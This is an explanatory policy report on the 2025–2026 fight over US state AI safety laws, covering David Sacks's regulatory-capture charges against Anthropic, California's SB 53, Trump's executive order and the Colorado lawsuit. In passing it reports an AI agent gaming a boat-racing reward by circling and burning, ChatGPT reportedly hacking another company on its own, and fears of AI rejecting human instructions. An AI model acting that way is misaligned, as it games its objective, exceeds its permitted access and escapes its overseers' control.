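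The people who wrote the bills had their own reasons for doing so. Wiener had been working on frontier AI for about a year and a half when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the bill drew on recommendations from Newsom's expert group. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy, co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, which in California means that they helped to draft and promote them. Gizmodo concluded that there was "not much evidence" that Anthropic had single-handedly caused states to adopt AI protections.

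The phrase "state regulatory frenzy" also covers the many state AI bills unrelated to frontier models. Anthropic's support for one California bill can't explain those, especially the ones Republican governors signed.

Sacks's claim is better supported when it comes to the moratorium. If Congress had passed it, California could not have enforced SB 53 for ten years, and New York would have had little reason to finish the RAISE Act. Anthropic openly fought the moratorium. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times* in June 2025. The company spent $910,000 on federal lobbying between April and June, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Politico figures cited by Gizmodo. It also hired Continental Strategy, a Washington lobbying firm.

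Anthropic helped keep the states free to legislate, but it is unclear how much. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99–1, and many other organisations opposed it too. Anthropic had been trying to win over Republican senators for a few months, which probably wasn't what moved nearly all of them. The spending figure covers lobbying in Washington on every subject, and doesn't cover what Anthropic did in Sacramento or Albany. OpenAI, which was warning Newsom about a patchwork of state laws that summer, spent more on lobbying in 2024 than Anthropic spent in 2025 before Sacks complained.

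Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have mattered more than its late date suggests, because no other major AI company publicly supported the bill before it passed. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after much of the industry attacked it, and this time supporters could point to a leading developer that was willing to accept the law. Anthropic also influenced the text, and Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, before any of this, but that vote is weaker evidence against Sacks's claim than it seems, because Wiener added the main disclosure duties only in July.

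Anthropic's backers and the safety movement's donors do overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million in it. Moskovitz's philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He is also a large donor to Democrats, which gives some basis to Krishnan's remark about allies on the left.

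But that group was campaigning for SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking Wiener to weaken it. If Anthropic had been running a network of safety organisations, it would presumably have got them to agree with it on the most important bill of the year. The shared donors show that the same few people made it possible for both the company and the advocates to grow, but not that the company was directing the advocates.

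A year later Sacks claimed that Anthropic had been "funding all of them for years", according to Freedom Bunker's *Was Jensen Taken Out Over Open Source?* (2026). The article mentions one large gift from Anthropic, $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and controls on chip exports. Anthropic has said that the group can't use the money to influence elections. Two former congressmen, one from each party, launched Public First in November 2025, nearly two months after Newsom signed SB 53. The gift is therefore good evidence that Anthropic now pays for advocacy, but it doesn't show how California got its law.

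### Whether the laws favour Anthropic over start-ups

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold again weakens Sacks's concern for start-ups, and Anthropic is well above it. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He added that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

A better version of the capture argument concerns Anthropic's large competitors, not start-ups. A company can gain from a rule that costs it little and costs its competitors more. Anthropic had voluntarily maintained a public safety policy since 2023, so SB 53 mostly required it to continue what it was already doing. A large rival without such a policy would have to write one and would face fines for not following it.

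This motive is plausible, though the advantage to Anthropic looks small. OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks, so the law required little new from Anthropic's two strongest competitors. The fines are also small for companies of their size. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it was "pleased" and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Those comments are weak evidence, because companies are often polite about laws they can no longer stop, but firms that felt a rival had used the law against them would probably have complained more.

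Some people who dislike Sacks also support the capture argument. 404 Media noted that many of the AI industry's harshest critics think its talk of danger is self-serving because it makes the companies look powerful, and that some believe established firms use that impression to shape regulation. Gizmodo called capture "a real concern" and recalled that technology companies had got states to pass privacy laws the industry liked a few years before. It then directed the same charge at Sacks, whose firm Craft Ventures had invested in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement of the funding highlighted his White House job. This is a reason to be careful with Sacks's account, though his argument could still be right.

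A separate worry is that a company could support light disclosure rules like SB 53's first and ask for licences later, once legislators were used to regulating AI. There was little evidence for this in 2025. That July, Anthropic responded to the White House's AI policy plan with *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which asked for "AI development transparency standards", roughly what SB 53 contains. By the summer of 2026, Sacks had more evidence to support the suspicion.

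### Whether the safety case is a pretext

Nobody can observe Amodei's motives directly, but he and Clark warned about AI risks before they had a company to protect with regulation, which is evidence against the pretext theory. In December 2016, four years before Anthropic existed, both men worked at OpenAI and published a post about an AI system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system had found that it could score more by driving in circles and setting its boat on fire than by finishing the race. They presented this as a small example of a general danger, that a system may pursue the goal it was given in a way nobody intended.

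People can profit from saying what they sincerely believe. Fear of AI might have drawn Clark and Amodei into the field and later become useful in lobbying. The evidence isn't enough to separate sincere belief from self-interest, and a sincere lobbyist may still exaggerate.

Sacks has never quite said that the risks are invented. In the May 2025 episode he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but objected that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence. In June 2026 he described Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, as being at the level of a cyber weapon. In a clip that circulated on 1 December 2026, he worried about a company that trains a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, "free to reject the instructions of humans", and called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". He was attacking Anthropic, but he feared an AI system escaping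 human control, which is one of the three kinds of catastrophe that SB 53 covers.

His sharpest criticism came in September 2026, when he told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if Amodei thought frontier AI would end humanity. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports him saying that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it". Many people who are frightened of AI raise the same objection. Anthropic usually answers that others will build the technology anyway and may take less care. People who find that unconvincing can still think that companies should publish safety plans, and distrusting Anthropic gives them more reason to want a law that makes it keep its promises.

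### From state laws to federal proposals in 2026

After Sacks left his White House post in March 2026, his target shifted to possible federal action. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mythos alarmed the White House enough in May for officials to consider checking frontier models before release. Trump softened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that a 90-day review would slow American companies down. State laws now came up mainly as rules that a federal rulebook would replace.

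In June Sacks attacked doomerism on the left. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator who votes with the Democrats, had proposed giving the federal government shares in the top AI companies, and Sacks called the idea a "stupidity tax". Ma (2026) pointed out in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump had hinted he liked the idea of public stakes, which made it hard to turn into a party-line issue.

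A few days later, on *Kudlow*, Sacks said that AI had "become the new climate change", an "imminent catastrophe" that people used to justify government intervention on very little evidence. Few comparisons could be more likely to turn Republicans against the laws, because climate change is perhaps the best-known scientific risk that divides Americans by party. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* also quotes a milder passage, in which he said he was "open to evidence" and would act if there proved to be a problem. He still preferred one federal rulebook to a patchwork of state laws. He feared an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

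In August, David Sacks expressed that fear by saying that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. The dispute began on All-In, where the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, and Amodei replied at length on X that the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier developers while helping smaller ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei mentioned exemptions based on revenue or training costs, and said that both sides oversimplified because everything depended on the contents of a given regulation.

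Sacks was now opposing a plan modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. He argued that the "self-regulating" label disguised a new agency that would test and approve models before release, and that models would sit in a queue while China caught up.

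The capture argument is much stronger here than it was against SB 53. A company can keep selling its product if it only has to publish a safety plan, but not if it has to wait for approval, and a large firm with plenty of cash and lawyers will survive the wait better than a small one. Exempting small firms would help, as Amodei said, but a challenger building a cutting-edge model would still have to wait. Kahn, who disagrees with Sacks, conceded that big restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than family businesses do, but he answered that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with food safety rules.

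None of this applies to the state laws, since neither California nor New York requires approval before release. The plan does partly support the suspicion that further regulation would follow disclosure rules. Anthropic also looks less unusual if the head of Google's AI laboratory wanted the same agency. Either the plan served large developers in general, or several of them were worried about the same thing.

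In September, during the midterm election campaign, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei then called on AI companies to slow down. On 14 September, Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" and argued that political actors had an incentive to stoke fear of AI in an election season. Two days later, at a Politico event, he described a "fear-mongering playbook" that advocacy groups and the media used "over and over again". Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, noted that his remarks resembled those of Trump, who had just dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as a "hoax". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's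 resignation.

Musk, who had written "Indeed" under Sacks's attack on Hoffman eleven months earlier, broadly backed Amodei's call to slow down, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sacks could reply that they were incumbents who would gain from a barrier to entry, but he could no longer say that Anthropic was alone or that everyone who was alarmed was on Hoffman's side politically.

Basu reported that people inside the AI laboratories had begun to fear that warnings about catastrophic risk would come to count as opposition to Trump. This is evidence that the people most exposed to partisan labeling expected such warnings to be seen as partisan, though they may have been wrong about how voters, or even most Republicans in Congress, would see them.

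After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Sacks's warnings became more extreme. On the All-In episode of 7 November, he said it was "100%" certain that Democrats would push for AI legislation. He predicted that a federal department would have to approve every frontier model and that officials would use this power against "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", as he said the government had done with social media during the pandemic. He said this would create "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports these remarks approvingly but also includes much of the material needed to check them.

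The first half of the forecast had some basis. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, had campaigned for a cabinet-level AI safety agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. The second half of the forecast did not follow from anything the article cites. As the article describes it, El-Sayed's plan was about dangerous models and a pause in development. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wanted independent experts to test models against safety standards. Neither proposal mentions disinformation. An agency that can block models could abuse that power, and conservatives who remember the pandemic have a reason to ask for limits written into any law. But that is an argument about how to draft the power, and it applies whichever party holds it.

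Republicans had also sought government control over access to models. Before the election, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Cruz had been negotiating with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. In June, Trump's Commerce Department had restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and Sacks had publicly made the administration's case. Five months later, in November, he was warning that Democrats would take control of which models people could use.

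A week later he said that the "safetyists" wanted "extreme centralization of power in the hands of the government". He complained that "no one in Congress" wanted to go after Anthropic, because it was offering them "ultimate power". Taken literally, his complaint applies to Republicans as well as Democrats.

Some Republicans were making the opposite case to their own party. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement and ran John Cornyn's Senate campaign, now works with his wife Randan to bring conservatives, parents and religious leaders into the campaign to prevent AI catastrophe. "MAGA voters support safeguards," he said in Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, and a Fortune headline in May 2026 made much the same claim. Steinhauser is a campaigner, so his claim about voters needs polling to support it. He blames the White House's position on money it receives from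 large technology companies. Randan Steinhauser says Republicans often answer that China will build the technology if America doesn't.

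## Executive orders, policy frameworks and federal lawsuits

Sacks's claim that fear-mongering had produced the state laws nearly became the president's official position. On 19 November 2025, the administration circulated a six-page draft of an executive order that attacked SB 53 and the people supposedly behind it. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December, without any mention of SB 53 or those people. In 2026, federal agencies missed several of the deadlines he had set. They attacked Colorado's law rather than SB 53.

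### The leaked draft and the signed order

Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), which drew on a copy of the draft order and a separate summary, reported that the draft involved Sacks in most of the work it gave to federal agencies. The draft's wording was still changing at that point.

The draft executive order called California's SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. It said Colorado's law might force AI models to "embed DEI in their programming", and it blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) called the draft as much "a political screed" as a policy document.

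Five weeks earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The line in the draft is so similar that he, or someone borrowing from him, probably wrote it. The draft didn't name Anthropic. The accusation also made little sense when applied to Colorado, whose legislators had worried about biased hiring software, not catastrophe.

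The drafters had a point about SB 53, because no AI model had caused a disaster on the scale the law describes. But the law mostly requires companies to look for such dangers and publish what they find, and even someone who doubts the dangers exist could want to know the results.

The two texts differ most in the opening section, where Trump gives his reasons for acting.

| Subject | Draft of 19 November 2025 | Order of 11 December 2025 |
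|---|---|---|
| Title | Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy | Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence |
| SB 53 | Rests on "purely speculative suspicion" | Not mentioned |
| People behind the laws | Proponents of "fear-based regulatory capture" | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's law | May make models "embed DEI" and give false results | May make models give false results |
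| Bias required by other states | No claim | State laws increasingly require "ideological bias" |
| Reach of state laws | The "most restrictive states" dictate national policy | State laws "sometimes" regulate beyond their borders |
| Congress | Trump's advisers will draft a recommended law | The same, and the administration "must act with the Congress" |
| State laws exempt from the recommended preemption | None | Child safety, data centres, the state's own use of AI, and other topics to be decided |

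The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names one state law, Colorado's. It contains neither "woke" nor "DEI" and refers to no party, although Trump accuses his predecessor of trying to "paralyze" the AI industry. He still objects to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes," which he says is hardest on start-ups.

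On ideology, Trump's signed order is milder in tone than the draft but broader in scope. The draft accused only Colorado of putting politics into AI models. The signed order makes the accusation against "State laws" in general and gives Colorado's as its only example, so a reader could easily assume that California and New York had passed similar laws.

The order no longer named California, but it kept the draft's clauses most likely to affect SB 53 almost word for word. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly disclosure laws. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make developers "disclose or report information" in ways that might violate the First Amendment. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

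It isn't clear why the drafters cut the passages on catastrophic risk and regulatory capture. They may have wanted to make the order easier to defend in court, where a judge might question why a president was criticizing a law's supporters. They may also have wanted to win over Republicans who disliked the plan, which would explain the new exemption for child safety and the promise to work with Congress. The title seems to have changed late, since the web address of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still contains the old one.

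The text of the order is weaker evidence of partisan framing than the speeches. Officials who take their instructions from the order would read that Colorado had forced bias into AI, but they would find no mention of doomers and no suggestion that preventing catastrophes was a Democratic cause.

### How the order was meant to work

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. On the day the draft leaked, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said in a statement quoted by Hendrix, "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop." Trump therefore had to work indirectly, through lawsuits, federal money and agencies' existing powers.

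He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It could argue that a law interfered with interstate commerce, was preempted by existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful. Hendrix relays an observation that the interstate commerce argument resembled one in a recent policy paper from Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm.

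The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. It had to identify the "onerous" ones and say which the task force should consider challenging. Trump required the department to include any law that makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs". He also allowed the department to praise state laws that promote innovation, an option not in the draft.

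States with laws on the list could then lose money. The main threat was to funding from BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal programme for extending high-speed internet. The order would make those states ineligible for its "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they have paid for building networks. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of about $21 billion for these funds nationwide. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep it, but would have to promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

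The legal basis for this threat was doubtful. Congress created the broadband programme and set its terms, and the order limits the threat to what federal law allows. In Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026), Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said the government has limited power to change grant conditions on its own. He called the whole plan "a hodgepodge" of faulty legal theories. Even an unlawful threat can work, though, because a state that depends on the money may not want to spend two years in court challenging it.

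The exemptions apply only to the law that Sacks and Kratsios were to draft for Congress, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing a state over a child safety rule. Trump promised that states could go on protecting children from AI, but the exemptions don't cover catastrophic risks such as weapons or cyberattacks.

Sacks suggested that the administration would be selective. On Bloomberg Television the day after the signing, he called Colorado the worst case and was unsure whether the government would act against California or New York, according to Bloomberg Government. He was just as non-committal with Hewitt four days later.

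Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, in a memo to Justice Department staff that CBS News obtained (*DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). She told it to consult Sacks, among others, about which laws to challenge. According to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026), Bondi would chair it, with the associate attorney general as her deputy and members from the department's most senior offices. Mondaq contrasts this with airlines and new-car emissions, where Congress passed a statute before the federal government took over from the states. The task force had no such statute, so it had to persuade judges to rule against state laws one at a time.

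### The missing Commerce list

Most of the order's threats depend on the Commerce Department's list. The broadband penalty applies only to states on the list, and the FCC's 90-day deadline to start work on a disclosure standard begins only when the department publishes the list. If officials included SB 53, it would be the first official finding that a law against AI catastrophes was an unacceptable burden.

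Republicans in Congress tried to influence the Commerce Department's choices. In a letter released by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, they warned the department about "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations" and the danger of losing AI leadership to the Chinese Communist Party. They also accepted that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many of the risks of AI.

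The department missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that three of the steps due on 11 March, including the list, were unfinished or unannounced, and that the delay was raising doubts about how hard the administration would push. That spring, the law firm Proskauer (2026) found that neither the list nor the notice about broadband money was public.

One source, AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* (2026), contradicts them. It reports that the department published its assessment on the deadline, 11 March, and named both SB 53 and the Colorado AI Act. The wiki is unreliable. Axios was following the deadlines closely and could hardly have missed a published list for six weeks, and Proskauer's lawyers had clients who needed to know about it.

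The evidence after May is thinner. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) lists the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. A Commerce Department list that named SB 53 would probably have been included. Its absence most likely means the department never published one.

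The department may have been slow, or its lawyers may have found the task harder than expected. It may also have been reluctant to list Republican states. Texas and Utah had AI laws too, and leaving them off would have made the list look like punishment for voting Democratic, while including them would have angered Republican governors. No official has confirmed any of these explanations, so the missing list is poor evidence that the administration had come to accept SB 53.

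### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, days before Sacks's departure, the White House published a legislative framework, the recommendation to Congress that Trump had asked for. In it, the White House repeated the order's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and said that states should not regulate AI development.

Banning states from regulating AI development would remove almost everything in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both laws place their duties on the companies that develop the largest models. It would remove less of Colorado's act, the law that Republicans called woke. That act also covered employers, lenders and other businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, and rules for those businesses could have survived. The administration had used Colorado as its example for months, but its proposal for Congress would have affected California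 and New York most.

The reasoning is structural, in that rules on development affect customers in every state, while a state that regulates how its own employers use AI mostly affects its own residents. Someone could find this division sensible and still want strict federal rules on catastrophic risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objected on the day the framework was published that it was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported.

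The framework had no legal force unless Congress enacted it. But it made clear what the White House wanted for the frontier laws, which the order had left open. The administration's objections also weren't limited to Democrats' bills. In February the White House had said it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by a Republican legislator in Utah.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 to stop the Colorado AI Act from taking effect in June. About two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case and filed its own complaint, and the court let it in. Reports about the department's role seem to conflict because it joined xAI's lawsuit instead of starting one. Mondaq wrote in March that the task force had not sued anyone, while Broadband Breakfast later referred to suits by both xAI and the Justice Department.

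National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes the different arguments in the two complaints. xAI relied partly on the First Amendment, saying that Colorado would force it to retrain or restrict Grok to match the state's views on fairness, and that the law's disclosure rules compelled it to speak. It also relied on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not burden interstate commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law. According to xAI, Colorado was regulating any AI system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer had built it.

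The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorising companies to discriminate by race and sex. The law defined algorithmic discrimination to include unequal effects on protected groups, but exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This argument turned the complaint about "woke AI" into a legal claim, with the exemption as a specific target.

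The claim would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither law divides people into protected groups or tells a company how to treat them. xAI's arguments are closer to those needed to challenge the frontier laws. A court that struck down Colorado's disclosure rules as compelled speech might have had doubts about California's. The argument about reach could also apply to SB 53, which has no territorial limit.

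No court ruled on these arguments, because Colorado replaced the act on 14 May. The administration could claim a success, since Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed a weaker law while the federal government was suing his state. But Polis had long wanted changes, so the lawsuit can't fully explain the new law. The case also set no precedent that the government could use in California.

### Whether the government sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act

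The administration does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. News coverage up to the end of November 2026 shows no sign of a federal suit against either law, and Broadband Breakfast was still asking that month whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. Only the court dockets could completely rule out a filing, but the press would very likely have reported a federal suit against California's best-known AI law.

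The order did not prevent such a lawsuit. Mondaq attributed the lack of lawsuits in March partly to the order's sequence, in which Commerce would first identify laws and then refer them. But Trump had told the task force to challenge inconsistent laws "including, if appropriate" those on the list, so it could act without waiting. The Justice Department did so in April, when it joined the Colorado case with no list in place. The laws' effective dates did not prevent a lawsuit either. SB 53 had been in force since January, and although the RAISE Act would not take effect until 2027, the department had joined the Colorado case before Colorado's law took effect.

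A federal suit against SB 53 would have been difficult. The government could not easily argue that federal law preempted it, because Congress had passed no conflicting rules on frontier AI safety. A First Amendment challenge to the law's disclosure requirements was more promising, but the government also requires companies to disclose risks, in medicine and finance for instance, and might not want a broad ruling against compelled disclosure. California could also point out that its law applies equally to companies inside and outside the state, which would help it against a Commerce Clause challenge.

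California kept regulating AI companies in the meantime. On 15 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Three days earlier, four nonprofit groups had asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, says they relied on the state's unfair competition law. That law long predates frontier AI legislation and would have remained in force even if a federal challenge to SB 53 had succeeded.

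The nationwide effect was also limited. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), another Associated Press report, found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning six months earlier.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was also late with its part of the order. On 1 July 2026 its members voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Trump had wanted the statement by 11 March.

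The legal theory starts with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that the commission would use it against companies that secretly steer their systems' answers towards a goal, such as an ideological one, that users have not asked for and would not expect. If a state law required a company to do this, the company could not obey both the state and the FTC, and federal law would override the state law through implied preemption.

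The phrase "truthful outputs" in Trump's order puts the complaint about woke AI in legal terms. Hendrix noticed the connection in November 2025, when he compared the draft with Trump's earlier order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The FTC (2026) made the link to state politics clearer in its announcement, which said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies" into changing what their models say in order to advance "the state's ideological objectives", and that federal law impliedly preempted such an act wherever the two conflicted.

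Colorado had repealed that act seven weeks earlier. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the repealed law was at the centre of the federal effort. By the summer of 2026, the administration's only named example of a state forcing ideology into AI was a repealed law that nobody had ever enforced. The commission neither dropped the example nor found another, which suggests that Colorado's original act was by far its best case.

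The statement would have little effect on SB 53 even if courts accepted the theory. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no issue for the FTC, and a safety plan under SB 53 has similar aims. The theory also concerns hidden steering, and SB 53 requires developers to tell the public how they test and control their models, which should make it harder for companies that comply to deceive their users.

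Critics doubted that the theory would work against any state. In comments to the FTC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the commission the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF also argued that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that the statement was vague enough for officials to use it to informally pressure AI companies. EPIC also argued in its comments that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

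### The administration's own measures on frontier risk

In a November 2025 draft, the administration dismissed the danger behind SB 53 as speculative. In 2026 it took several steps that suggest it took the danger seriously.

The Commerce Department still seems not to have published its list of onerous state laws, but in June it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models on national security grounds. A government might do this to protect valuable technology from rivals even if it thought the models harmless. The administration had also been quarrelling with Anthropic for months, so some people will suspect a grudge. But Sacks, who defended the decision, likened Mythos to a cyber weapon the same month.

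The June directive concerned people misusing a model, while SB 53 also covers models that cause harm on their own. That danger looked less remote after July, when, as the Associated Press put it, OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

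The accord suggests that the administration saw some of the risk as arising inside AI companies, because it relies on internal controls and auditors. Keeping foreigners away from the companies' models would not address that risk. The accord also overlaps with California's bills, especially SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. Cruz had called that bill "so left-wing" fifteen months before a Republican president asked companies to accept outside auditors as a matter of honour.

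Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment is weaker evidence than the accord because an intelligence chief might work on AI accidents, Chinese progress or both, and the force's name doesn't show which. The government's AI testing centre now also has "Super Intelligence" in its title. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the administration has renamed it twice, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects Democrats in Congress to ask how the centre's mission has changed.

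Trump and Sacks did not move steadily toward taking AI catastrophe more seriously, though they might say they changed their minds as the technology changed. An official could reasonably have called catastrophe speculative in November 2025 and taken it more seriously after Mythos and the July hack. But two weeks before the accord, Trump was still talking of a "hoax" and Sacks of a panic. In November, the Associated Press described Trump as encouraging companies to police themselves while being open to more guardrails.

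A more consistent reading is that the administration objected less to the idea of frontier risk than to states regulating it, and to any binding rule that might slow the companies down. On that reading, it could accept the June directive because Washington controlled it, and the accord because it was voluntary. The structural complaint about California still stands, since a person who takes the danger seriously may well prefer one national response. But the administration's own conduct is the best evidence that the draft was wrong to claim SB 53 rested on mere suspicion.

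Republicans who took their lead from Trump were therefore getting mixed signals by the autumn of 2026. He had called the alarm a hoax and then signed a safety agreement alongside the head of Anthropic. If party cues were turning Republicans against catastrophic-risk rules, his signing was a cue in the opposite direction.

The accord left state laws unchanged. In November, WilmerHale advised companies to check that any voluntary commitments matched their obligations under state and local law, which would be unnecessary if the accord had replaced those obligations. A large developer still risks a fine in California if it violates its published safety framework, but it faces no penalty in court for breaking its commitments to Trump.

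## Votes and bills in Congress

Congress could override SB 53 with a statute, whereas Trump could not repeal it through an executive order or an accord with AI companies. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws and failed both times, partly because other Republicans opposed the attempts. In 2026 members of both parties proposed national rules much like California's. Neither chamber had held a floor vote on any of those proposals by the end of November, so the bills that Republicans in Congress sponsored or cosponsored are the best evidence of how they regard catastrophic-risk rules.

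### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The House voted first, passing Trump's tax and spending bill by 215–214 on 22 May 2025. The bill included a clause that would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years. No Democrat voted for it. But members were also voting on taxes, health spending and border security, and some didn't know the AI clause was there. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in June that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

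Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill by simple majority under a budget procedure that requires every provision to have a direct effect on federal finances. A plain ban on state laws had no such effect, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal funding. According to The Texas Tribune, states could draw on a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said a loophole also put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk. If she was right, a state that kept its AI laws might have lost most of its federal money for rural internet.

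The Tribune named four Republicans among the clause's fiercest opponents: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Rand Paul of Kentucky. Hawley promised on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, that if they couldn't strip the clause from this bill, they would come back with another. The next day Blackburn sent Majority Leader John Thune a letter of protest, which Hawley also signed. Republicans held 53 seats, so those four could remove the clause if every Democrat joined them. John Cornyn of Texas was also uneasy, because his state had just adopted an AI law.

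To win Blackburn's support, Cruz agreed with her on 29 June to cut the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have cancelled much of the exemption, since a company could call almost any duty a burden. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed an amendment to remove the ban from the bill. The Senate adopted it by 99–1 in the early hours of 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

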